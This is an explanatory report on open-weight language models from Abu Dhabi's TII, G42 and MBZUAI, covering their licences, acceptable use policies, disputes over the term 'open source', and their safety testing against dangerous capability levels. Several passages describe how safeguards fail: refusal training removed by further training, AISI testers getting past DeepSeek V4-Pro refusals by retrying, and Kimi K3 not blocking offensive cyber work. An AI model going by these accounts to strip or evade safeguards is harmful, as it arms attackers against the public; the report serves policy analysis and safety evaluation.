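# Open-weight AI models from Abu Dhabi's state-backed developers, and whether releases would continue at dangerous capability levels

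## Background: the three developers and what publishing weights does

Three organisations in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), build large language models with government backing and publish them for anyone to download. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes Falcon, the technology company G42 makes Jais, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes K2. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of examples, and the strongest models now also write software and find flaws in it. In September 2026 MBZUAI published Abu Dhabi's latest major release, a family of six models called K2 Horizon.

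OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, sell access to their most capable models, which they keep on computers they control. They can later cut off that access, which a developer cannot do once it has published a model's weights. This difference matters much more once a model can do serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack that used to take a skilled specialist days. It is an open question whether the Abu Dhabi developers would publish such a model, and who could prevent them.

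### The three developers

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a research centre within the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body that oversees technology research in the UAE, according to TII's *Falcon Team* page. ATRC says both bodies were founded in 2020 and the Falcon language model launched in 2023. TII also works outside language models, and in 2021 it released a library for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

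G42 is a technology holding company that runs data centres in the Middle East and elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that the UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, and that Microsoft had agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the company and place Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on its board. G42 developed Jais, an Arabic model, with MBZUAI and the American chip maker Cerebras, according to Microsoft, so the three Abu Dhabi developers are not entirely separate.

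MBZUAI is a graduate research university named after the UAE's president. Its *About* page also describes it as a "strategic think tank" for government and business. The university set up the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in October 2023 (MBZUAI, *Innovation accelerated*, 2023). IFM is the laboratory that builds the K2 models.

### Weights and degrees of openness

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model predicts its training text well. The final numbers are the model's weights, and they store what it has learned. Someone who has the weights and a comparatively short program that uses them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. According to MBZUAI (2026), K2 Horizon's smallest model has 0.9 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and its largest has 375 billion.

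A model has open weights when anyone may download them, even if the licence restricts their use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists some open-weight models in its database as unrestricted and others, such as Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot, as restricted in use.

"Open source" is a narrower term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Because this takes more than the weights, the developer must also supply the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have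 to release all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of medical AI, where the law may allow a developer to train on records but not to share them. In that case, the developer can provide a detailed description of the data instead.

The definition contains no safety condition. The Initiative treats responsible development, including government regulation, as a separate conversation, so a model could meet the definition and still be dangerous. Volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and two models from LLM360, the open-model project whose name also appears on K2, passed. The volunteers thought Falcon would probably pass if TII changed its licence terms. The Initiative does not regard these results as certification.

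A fully open release adds the training data, the code, the logs of the training run and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from points along the way. The K2 developers have their own word for something close to this, "360-open", and they use it in *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier K2 model. In a post about that model, MBZUAI lists what a developer has to ship besides the weights:

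- the text for the first, general stage of training, or at least its exact composition and the recipe for selecting it
- the later datasets, which teach the model to reason, follow instructions and use tools
- the logs, settings and infrastructure details

K2 Horizon came with its data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints, Reuters reported, so that researchers could retrace its development and reproduce the results.

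| | Open weights | Open source (Open Source AI Definition) | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Training code | optional | yes | yes |
| Training data | optional | what the developer may legally share, with a full description of the rest | yes |
| Logs and intermediate checkpoints | optional | optional | yes |
| Limits on use | possible | none | depends on the licence |

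Real releases don't fit these columns exactly. The European Open Source AI Index, a university project that checks models part by part, found downloadable weights for Falcon-H1, a TII model from May 2025, but no training code and only a small sample of the main training data. The index's *Falcon* entry also rates the licence as not open. Its *K2* (2026) entry lists an open licence for the code and model of K2 Think V2, released in January 2026, but calls the licensing of the datasets "complicated".

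The weights are enough for someone who only wants to use a model, harmfully or otherwise. The rest of a fully open release mostly helps people who want to study the model or build another. Intermediate checkpoints are a partial exception, since they can include versions saved before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

### What Apache 2.0 permits

Many open-weight developers use Apache 2.0, a software licence from January 2004. Each contributor grants the user a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable right to copy, change, distribute and sublicense the work (SPDX, *Apache License 2.0*, 2004). Each also grants a patent licence, which ends if the user sues, claiming that the work infringes a patent. People who pass the work on have to include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. They may not trade on the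 developer's name. The developer gives no warranty and, as far as the law allows, accepts no liability for damage.

The definition of open-source AI deliberately omits any list of forbidden uses. The sixth point of the older definition of open-source software bars licences from restricting the field in which people use a program. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives business and genetic research as examples. The aim was to stop licensors from shutting out commercial users. Under the same rule, the developer of a language model cannot forbid weapons work and still call the licence open source. To forbid it, the developer has to choose other terms and attach an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that binds the user.

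Such a policy gives the developer grounds for a legal claim against a user it can identify, but it doesn't stop that user from running the model. Its legal basis is also weaker than it looks, because it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on the question. Apache 2.0 grants rights irrevocably, so a developer that regrets a release can put its next model under stricter terms, but people who already have the old one keep their rights to it.

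### Why publication differs from access through an API

Most people use a closed model through a website or an application programming interface (API). They send a request over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. The weights never leave the developer's machines. The developer can see which account sent each request, screen the request and the answer with a classifier (a smaller program that checks for signs of misuse), keep a record and, if necessary, ban the user. When someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix them for everyone the same day. It can also withdraw the model.

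Publishing a model's weights removes these controls. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, described the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

First, nobody can recall published weights. People who have downloaded them can pass them on, and deleting the original page does not remove the other copies. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

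The developer also can no longer monitor use, because people can run the model on private machines, where the developer sees neither the requests nor the answers. A classifier that the developer supplies with the weights protects only users who choose to leave it on.

The only remaining safeguards are those the developer has trained into the model itself, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can undo this with further training, often easily, according to AISI. Sometimes refusals can be bypassed without any retraining. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's later Kimi K3, its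 safeguards did not block offensive cyber work at all.

A developer that publishes weights has to assess the model correctly before release, with the tests it has at the time, which is difficult. AISI thinks its test set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do, because the testers did not tune the models for the tasks, while a determined user can spend as long as they like tuning them.

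The same properties are why people want open weights. A hospital or a ministry can run such a model without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Open-weight models can also be used for defense. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used a Chinese one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the article, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. His point about speed holds even if attackers and defenders have exactly the same model.

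### Dangerous capability levels

A dangerous capability level is a level of ability, for example in cyberattack or weapons development, at which a developer or government says a model needs stronger safeguards. Several developers set these levels in a frontier safety framework, a published set of rules on which abilities require which safeguards.

OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, its first launch at that level. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical. It still released a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests, and reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. This arrangement works only while OpenAI alone holds the weights.

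Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on tests before release, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It also wrote that the model without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift, meaning they could do more harm with it than with the tools they already have. A model can therefore be below a company's highest level and still be one the company would not want available without safeguards.

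### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so these levels are not a distant concern for open-weight developers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are too uncertain to show much. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and GPT-5.5, released the same month, scores 158.2, but their margins of error overlap.

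For cyberattacks, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. It first tested models on 70 separate tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded novice to those for an expert with ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. AISI also used simulated company networks, each with about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such simulations and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network.

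OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February. By June, GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone could download, had matched it on AISI's separate tasks. This does not show that GLM-5.2 would meet OpenAI's definition of High, and OpenAI had applied the label to its own model only as a precaution. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models, but GLM-5.2 could trail those models and still have reached a level that OpenAI took seriously a few months earlier.

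A later estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the cyber gap a little wider, at six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Two weeks later, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

If a lag of six or seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, an open model of similar cyber ability would appear around March or April 2027. This date is only a calculation from the lag, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The first open model at that level might not come from Abu Dhabi. The leading open models in these comparisons are Chinese, and in December 2025 the K2 team claimed only that K2-V2 approached Qwen3-235B, an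 Alibaba model from earlier that year.

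## Falcon: TII's changing licences, 2023 to 2026

TII has used at least six licences for Falcon since May 2023. The first entitled TII to a share of commercial users' revenue. The second, Apache 2.0, set no limits on use. Each of the four since then forbids a short list of uses. Anyone could download the weights under all six, so the licences differ only in what TII could demand of users afterwards.

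### The first licence and its royalty

The licence TII (2023) wrote that May covers six models: Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, an instruction-following version of each, Falcon-RW-1B and Falcon-RW-7B. The numbers give the size in billions of parameters. Falcon-40B took first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, ahead of Meta's LLaMA, according to *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. TII had trained the model on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 820 billion of them from RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages.

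Non-commercial users paid nothing. Anyone who expected revenue from using Falcon had to write to TII for permission first. If TII agreed, the user had to report once a year all revenue that came directly or indirectly from Falcon, and pay TII a share of anything above $1 million. The share was 10% unless TII set a different rate for that case.

A company that earned $3 million in a year from a translation service built on Falcon would have owed a royalty of $200,000, which is 10% of its revenue above the first $1 million. A company that earned $900,000 would have owed nothing, but it would still have needed permission and had to report its revenue.

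The licence also covered models that people trained on Falcon's output, so a company could not avoid the royalty by training a new model on text Falcon had written. Non-commercial users who altered Falcon had to publish their version under the same terms. But the licence had no list of forbidden uses, so someone who wanted free help with malware broke none of its terms. TII would learn the names of its commercial users from their applications, but this person had no reason to apply.

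TII quickly dropped the royalty and moved the models to Apache 2.0, as *Falcon Ascends* reports. Gulf Business, in *UAE’s Falcon 40B AI model is now royalty free*, attributes the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". TII also stopped requiring applications, which had been its only record of who was building on Falcon. People who hold Falcon-40B under Apache 2.0 keep those terms, whatever TII writes into later licences.

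### Falcon 180B and the rule on hosting

TII released Falcon 180B, the largest Falcon so far, in September 2023 and wrote a new licence for it instead of using Apache 2.0 again. Most users, including commercial ones, pay nothing, but TII (2023) added an acceptable use policy and restricted selling access to the model.

Falcon 180B's licence bars anyone from offering the model to others as a shared or managed service through an API without a separate licence from TII. The restriction covers services for running the model and for fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. A cloud company that sells direct access to the model therefore needs a separate licence, for which TII may charge, but a firm that builds the model into a customer-service program does not, because the model works in the background of a finished product.

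The rule could have been a safeguard, although it looks purely commercial. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Falcon 180B takes up about 360 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory, so many people could use it only through someone else's service. Since TII approved those services one by one, it could have required them to screen requests and keep records. The public licence requires neither and lets TII set the terms for hosts.

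The licence also contains a drafting mistake. It requires redistributors to pass on the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but Section 8 covers trademarks and the hosting rules are in Section 9. A court might well disregard the mistake, though a redistributor could use it to dispute the requirement.

### From Falcon 2 to Falcon-H1

TII (2024) dropped the hosting rule with Falcon 2 11B in May 2024 but kept the acceptable use policy. It used nearly the same text for Falcon Mamba 7B in August. In December 2024 TII stopped writing a licence for each model and introduced the TII Falcon License, which applies to any model that carries its notice. TII used it for Falcon 3. Users must still credit TII in public statements about models they derive from Falcon.

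Falcon-H1 came out under the same licence in May 2025, as Middle East AI News reported in *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*. The largest version has 34 billion parameters.

| Model | Terms | Date of terms or release | Payment or hosting rule | Acceptable use policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B | TII Falcon LLM License | May 2023 | 10% of revenue above $1 million by default | no |
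| Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B | Apache 2.0 | soon afterwards | none | no |
| Falcon 180B | Falcon 180B TII License | September 2023 | hosting needs permission | yes |
| Falcon 2 11B | Falcon 2 11B TII License | May 2024 | none | yes |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | Falcon Mamba 7B TII License | August 2024 | none | yes |
| Falcon 3 | TII Falcon License | December 2024 | none | yes |
| Falcon-H1 | TII Falcon License | May 2025 | none | yes |
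| Falcon H1R 7B | TII Falcon License | January 2026 | none | yes |

TII relaxed its licence terms in 2023 to widen access, tightened them for a model that other companies might want to sell, and relaxed them again when it went back to smaller models. None of these changes was based on what the models could do.

### Releases since Falcon-H1

In January TII (2026) announced Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. That month TII (2026) also announced Falcon-H1 Arabic, in versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. TII also offers Falcon-H1-Tiny, whose reasoning versions have 0.6 billion and 0.09 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. TII's *Falcon Perception* collection on Hugging Face, last updated in April 2026, includes two models that work with images, Falcon Perception and Falcon-OCR.

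The newest releases date from 7 October 2026. Falcon-Emirati is a 7-billion-parameter language model for the UAE's Arabic dialect. Falcon-ASR, which has 1.6 billion parameters, turns speech into text, and Falcon-OCR-Arabic reads text from images and documents. The Gulf News article *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* names no licence for any of the three and says users will use Falcon-Emirati through a chat platform.

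TII has previously withheld a Falcon model's weights at launch, even though nobody thought the model dangerous. When TII launched Falcon Arabic alongside Falcon-H1 in May 2025, people could not yet download it, according to Middle East AI News. TII later listed a Falcon-Arabic collection on Hugging Face.

In November 2026 Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, again highlighted the three October models in an interview with WAM, the UAE's state news agency. He argued in *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (WAM, 2026) that Falcon shows how to build advanced AI without vast computing resources. The models' sizes fit his account, as no Falcon language model since 2023 has come near 180 billion parameters. A dangerous Falcon model would therefore have to come either from a change of strategy or from small models becoming much more capable.

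### The four prohibitions

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) for Falcon 180B fits on less than a page. Users agree not to use the model:

- in any way that breaks an applicable law or regulation
- to exploit or harm minors or other living beings, or to try to
- to generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 has the same four prohibitions. None of them is specific to weapons or cyberattacks.

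Most serious misuse would still break at least one of the policy's rules. Breaking into a company's network is a crime in most countries, and a biological weapon harms living beings. The policy is harder to apply when the user can claim to act legally. A government's hacking unit may have full authority under its own country's law, and lawyers could dispute whether the law of the victim's country is also "applicable". Searching software for flaws is often legal, but both defenders and attackers do it, and the policy has no rule for telling them apart.

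Other parts of the policy are far too broad. Read literally, they forbid a farmer to use Falcon to plan pest control, because insects are living beings, and a film critic to use it to disparage a director. TII presumably doesn't mind either use, but a policy this broad gives users little idea of what TII would object to.

The licence also requires users to make sure that anyone using the model on their behalf follows these rules. Users may not use the model's output to create something for a forbidden purpose. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must include the restrictions as enforceable terms in a contract with the next user.

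### How TII could change the policy after release

The Falcon 180B licence defines the acceptable use policy as the "latest version from time to time" on TII's website. Users must comply with it at all times and should check the website for updates. The later Falcon licences have the same clause. TII can therefore change the rules for a model that people downloaded years ago, without asking or individually notifying them.

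If TII became worried about cyberattacks, for example, it could ban writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and the ban would apply to existing users as well as new ones. It could also forbid all work on dangerous viruses, or remove an existing prohibition. The clause doesn't limit the subject of a new rule or set a notice period. TII doesn't appear to have used this power on Falcon 180B, since the policy on its website in July 2026 was still the September 2023 text.

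It is less clear how far TII could go in restricting use. The licence also grants users a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the model. If TII published a policy that forbade nearly everything, a user could argue that it amounted to revoking the licence. The text doesn't settle which clause takes precedence. A narrow ban on weapons work would be easier to defend, because it would leave most of the original rights intact.

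A change to TII's use policy would matter most to companies with a reputation to protect. A bank that runs Falcon has lawyers who read licences, and it would probably stop a use that TII had newly forbidden, but a criminal who already ignores the law would ignore the new policy too.

### What TII could do about a breach

The only termination clause in the Falcon licences concerns patents. A user who sues someone, claiming that Falcon infringes a patent, loses the patent licence for the model. TII wrote no equivalent clause for breaking the acceptable use policy, so the licences have no step at which TII declares a user's licence terminated.

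TII could still argue that someone who breaks the policy is using the model without permission, because it grants the licence "subject to" its terms. It could sue for breach of contract, or for copyright infringement if a court accepted that copyright covers weights. The licence doesn't name a governing law or a court for disputes, so TII would first have to establish where it could sue.

Before any of that, TII would have to find out about the misuse. If someone downloaded Falcon H1R 7B, trained away its refusals and used it to write ransomware on a computer at home, TII would not see it. Even if the ransomware were used in an attack, investigators might be unable to tell which model had written it. If they did identify the model and the attacker, the attacker would already be facing criminal charges much more serious than TII's claim, which could lead to an order to pay damages or to stop.

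TII has more control over how people use its models when it runs them itself, as it does in its mobile app. The app's terms, which took effect in November 2025, are more specific than the rules for the weights. They forbid users to upload malware, submit or generate content that promotes terrorism, or attempt to bypass safety systems. TII may enforce these rules by suspending an account, with or without notice, if it believes that the user has broken the terms or poses a risk. It may also revoke permission to use the app. UAE law governs the terms, and UAE courts hear disputes.

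TII could add the same list to the Falcon licence, but it would have no user accounts to suspend. For a model that could do serious harm, the licence is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the weights private.

### The dispute over "open source"

TII has continued to call its models open source under these licences. Its January 2026 press release announced Falcon H1R 7B as "an open-source model under the Falcon TII License". Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM*, which covers the Arabic model that people could not download at launch, describes all Falcon models as open source and available on Hugging Face.

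In a Hugging Face post titled *Falcon LLM is proprietary license, while deceptfully advertised as "Open Source"*, the user JLouisBiz compared the May 2023 licence with the definitions of the Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users may freely run, study, change and share. JLouisBiz objected mainly to the royalty, because a licence cannot be open source if it makes commercial users pay. JLouisBiz also objected to the different rules for commercial and non-commercial users, the compulsory credit to TII, and the missing source code, and asked TII to stop calling Falcon open source or to switch to a real open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

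Much of this is out of date. TII quickly withdrew the royalty, and its later licences give commercial users the same rights as everyone else, except for the hosting rule for Falcon 180B. The conclusion is still right because the later licences have an acceptable use policy, which the open-source definition does not allow. This reason is not in the post.

The complaint about source code also still applies, and TII's own definitions support it. The licences define "source" to include training data and software code, and "object" to include a trained model. They state that TII initially releases each model in object form only. The European Open Source AI Index found no training code for Falcon-H1 either, so a new licence alone would not make that model open source.

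No reply from TII appears under the post. The closest thing to a reply is Inc. Arabia's description of the licence as based on Apache 2.0 and promoting "responsible and ethical AI development". Someone could defend the acceptable use policy on those grounds, as a deliberate departure from open source, but that would be a reason to use another term, such as open weights. TII came close to changing its terminology in 2023. In May it warned readers that its licence differed from other "open source" licences, and in September it changed the phrase to "open access" licences in the warning for Falcon 180B. It left the warning out from Falcon 2 onwards.

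If TII chose Apache 2.0, as JLouisBiz asks, it would give up its written rules against misuse and its power to change them later. Those rules can prevent little misuse, so the loss to safety would be small.

### What TII tests before release

TII's Falcon website presents the models under the heading "Powering the Future of Responsible AI". The results TII announces with new models are about quality and speed.

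For Falcon H1R 7B, TII reported results in mathematics, coding, general reasoning and efficiency. The model scored 88.1% on AIME-24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, and produced up to 1,500 tokens a second on one chip when handling 64 requests at once. For Falcon-H1 Arabic, TII reported scores on a general Arabic leaderboard and on tests of science and Arab culture. Gulf News reported that Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of everyday expressions, heritage and poetry in the Emirati dialect.

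None of these results shows whether a model would help someone attack a network or make a weapon, how often it refuses harmful requests, or how easily a user can get past a refusal.

The coding results are the closest to evidence about cyberattacks, since finding and exploiting software flaws takes programming skill. In TII's comparison on harder coding tasks, Falcon H1R 7B scored 34%, against 33.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which has more than four times as many parameters. This is impressive for a small model, but Qwen3-32B was not among the strongest models even when it came out in 2025. Falcon H1R is very unlikely to match the open models that AISI found to be only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. TII probably did not release a dangerous model by accident in this case, although a general coding score is a poor way to check.

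*UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, in Computer Weekly, counts extensive community testing among the benefits of TII's open approach because it makes the models more robust over time. Testing after release works for ordinary faults, which TII can fix in the next version. But if the community discovered that a Falcon model could carry out serious cyberattacks, everyone who had downloaded it would already have that ability.

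## Jais: G42's Arabic models

Jais has simpler licences than Falcon. Inception, a subsidiary of G42, has published three generations of these Arabic and English models since August 2023, all under Apache 2.0, so Inception has no acceptable use policy to enforce and cannot add one later. Inception has been less consistent about which parts of a model it publishes and what it asks of people who download one.

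### From 13 to 70 billion parameters

The first Jais came out on 30 August 2023 with 13 billion parameters, according to Inception's *Meet JAIS, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic LLM Open Sourced by G42* (2023). The main obstacle was a shortage of Arabic text. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers had 72 billion Arabic tokens, 18 billion of them machine-translated from English. They estimated that this was enough for a model of only 6 or 7 billion parameters.

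The developers repeated the Arabic text 1.6 times and added twice as much English, plus some computer code. In their experiments, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture predicted Arabic text better than a 30-billion-parameter model trained only on Arabic. Jais models therefore also work in English, so a safety test in Arabic covers only one of their two languages.

G42 then released a 30-billion-parameter version after the first of four planned training phases. The model had trained on 427 billion tokens over about 45 days on 16 Cerebras machines, and the original training run continued after the release.

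In August 2024 Inception released a family of 20 models with between 590 million and 70 billion parameters (Middle East AI News, *G42 relaunches Inception with family of 20 open-source Jais AI models*). The largest, Jais 70B, is adapted from Meta's Llama 2. The developers doubled its vocabulary so that it splits Arabic words into fewer pieces, which makes it cheaper to run (Inception, *G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI Models*, 2024).

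Jais 2 followed on 9 December 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The paper *Jais 2* (Anwar, Freihat and colleagues, 2026) reports that both were trained from scratch on more than 600 billion Arabic tokens and 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training the larger model took about 9 × 10²³ operations, roughly thirty times as many as the first Jais.

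Jais 2 is strongest on Arabic culture. When the team tested models on interpreting dreams in the Arab tradition, Jais 2 70B scored 85%, against 62% for TII's Falcon-H1-34B. On 12 English tests it averaged 66.6%, against 69.5% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. Like the recent Falcon models, it is very unlikely to match the leading open models at cyberattacks.

| Generation | Release | Parameters | Developers on the model card | Licence | Training machines |
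|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | Apache 2.0 | Condor Galaxy 1 |
| Jais family | August 2024 | 590 million to 70 billion | Inception, Cerebras | Apache 2.0 | Condor Galaxy |
| Jais 2 | December 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | Apache 2.0 | Condor Galaxy 1 and 2, then Nvidia chips |

### Who did what

In *Jais-13b*, the model card for the first Jais, Inception claims the copyright and credits MBZUAI and Cerebras as co-developers. In the *Jais Family Model Card*, it credits only itself and Cerebras. According to MBZUAI (2025), the university took part again in Jais 2 through its laboratory, IFM.

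The list of core contributors to Jais 2 suggests how the partners divided the work. Gurpreet Gosal and Joel Hestness, whom the 2023 paper lists as Cerebras staff, appear under training and infrastructure. Fajri Koto, whom it lists under MBZUAI, appears under post-training, when a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Inception publishes the Jais weights on its Hugging Face account, so Inception, and therefore G42, would probably decide whether to withhold a future Jais model. The partners may have privately agreed otherwise.

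### Licences and registration

On the *Jais-13b* card, Inception says it releases the model under "a full open source license". It also prohibits any use that breaks the law, and says that people should not use the model for hate speech, misinformation or handling personal data. The licence, Apache 2.0, contains no such rules, and the card does not make them a condition of the licence. Someone who ignored them would probably keep the right to use Jais, even if they broke the law. Inception lists similar uses on the Jais 2 cards, but only calls them "inappropriate".

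Inception offers the whole Jais family under Apache 2.0, but the family includes 2024 models that build on Llama 2, which Meta published under its own licence with an acceptable use policy. Inception can grant its own rights in the adapted weights but not Meta's, so a careful company would check both licences. Jais 2 doesn't have this problem because the team trained it from scratch.

According to Inception's *Jais-2* page, in March 2026 people had to log in to Hugging Face, share their contact information and accept conditions to download the larger Jais 2 model. Inception could therefore keep a list of who downloaded it, much as TII could when it required applications for Falcon-40B. But Apache 2.0 allows anyone on the list to share the weights with people who haven't registered with Inception.

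In August 2026, the page for the smaller model, *Jais-2-8B-Chat*, had no such notice and showed 13,406 downloads in the past month. Inception either asked for registration only for the larger model or had stopped asking by then.

### Where the models were trained

All three generations were trained on Condor Galaxy, a network of supercomputers that Cerebras built with G42. The first Jais used 16 of the Cerebras machines in Condor Galaxy 1. Jais 2 used up to 64 machines in Condor Galaxy 1 and 2. The team switched to computers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips for the last stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model receives scores for its answers and learns from them.

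The early Condor Galaxy machines are reportedly in the United States. In their papers, the Jais teams describe the hardware in detail but give no addresses for the Cerebras machines or the computers with Nvidia chips.

The location matters because the American government has direct legal authority over a data centre in the United States, even if a foreign company rents it. If G42 trained a dangerous model there, the weights would be under American jurisdiction before anyone in Abu Dhabi had a copy. The Jais models are also poor evidence of what G42 could train in the UAE.

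### Safety work on the first Jais

Sahu and colleagues made Jais-chat safer mainly by training it on examples of refusals. They started with about 6,000 English questions designed to provoke harmful answers, each with a safe reply, and translated them into Arabic. They also collected about 1,000 Arabic examples on religion and politics. Further material brought the safety training data to roughly 22,000 examples in each language.

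The paper gives five English requests with the model's answers before and after this training. Asked for ways to kill the most people with one dollar, the model suggested buying a gun before the training and refused afterwards. It also stopped giving steps for laundering money. The paper's safety chapter gives no refusal rate for a larger set of questions, so the examples show that training could change an answer but not how reliably it did so.

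The developers added more safeguards to their own chat website. They wrote a system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation, instructing it to avoid harmful or illegal content. A keyword filter blocked obscene words, and two classifiers checked users' messages for offensive language and hate speech.

The hate-speech classifier labelled 96.6% of messages in the validation set correctly, but when hate speech is rare, a classifier can achieve high accuracy by seldom flagging anything. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 81%.

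Someone who runs Jais-chat at home can leave out all of these safeguards. The filters would also do little against the most dangerous requests, because they screen for rude, hateful or obscene wording, which a polite request for help with malware would not contain. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their safety measures are not foolproof and urge anyone deploying the models to test them further first.

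### Safety tests of Jais 2

Anwar and colleagues did much more safety work on Jais 2. They generated 116,000 questions and safe answers covering 30 kinds of risk, and prepared another 136,000 examples that explain why a phrase is or isn't offensive. They then tested the models on three Arabic-language benchmarks.

The main benchmark has about 5,800 questions. About 2,700 cover general harms, including misinformation, discrimination and malicious use, and about 3,100 cover politics, religion and history in the Arab world. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was safe. It judged answers to the regional questions twice, once from a government's perspective and once from the opposition's. The team ran the test with and without a safety-focused system prompt.

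| Share of answers judged safe | General | Regional, government's perspective | Regional, opposition's perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B, no safety prompt | 80.8% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| Jais 2 8B, with safety prompt | 84.5% | 93.8% | 98.4% |
| Jais 2 70B, no safety prompt | 82.8% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Jais 2 70B, with safety prompt | 88.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

The general questions are the most relevant to serious misuse, and the models do worst on them. The larger model gave an unsafe answer to about one general question in six without the prompt and about one in eight with it. The prompt helped far more with political questions, where it removed over 90% of the unsafe answers from either perspective.

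The results without the prompt are the better guide to how the published weights behave, because a user can leave the prompt out. Even these results apply only if nobody has trained away the model's refusals.

"Safe" also has an unusual meaning in the regional half of the test. For disputes between countries, GPT-5 had to check whether an answer would "confirm the country's narrative and affirm its sovereign rights and historical claims". An answer could therefore lose marks for questioning a government's account of a border dispute. Answers were also judged from the opposition's perspective, which was meant to balance the test, but neither perspective is relevant to whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

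The team also changed one of the criteria for the regional questions, which had originally been whether the model refused to answer. When Anwar and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that GPT-4o, the original judge, had marked many harmless answers as unsafe, so they accepted an unbiased answer as well as a refusal. This is sensible for political questions, but the new scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

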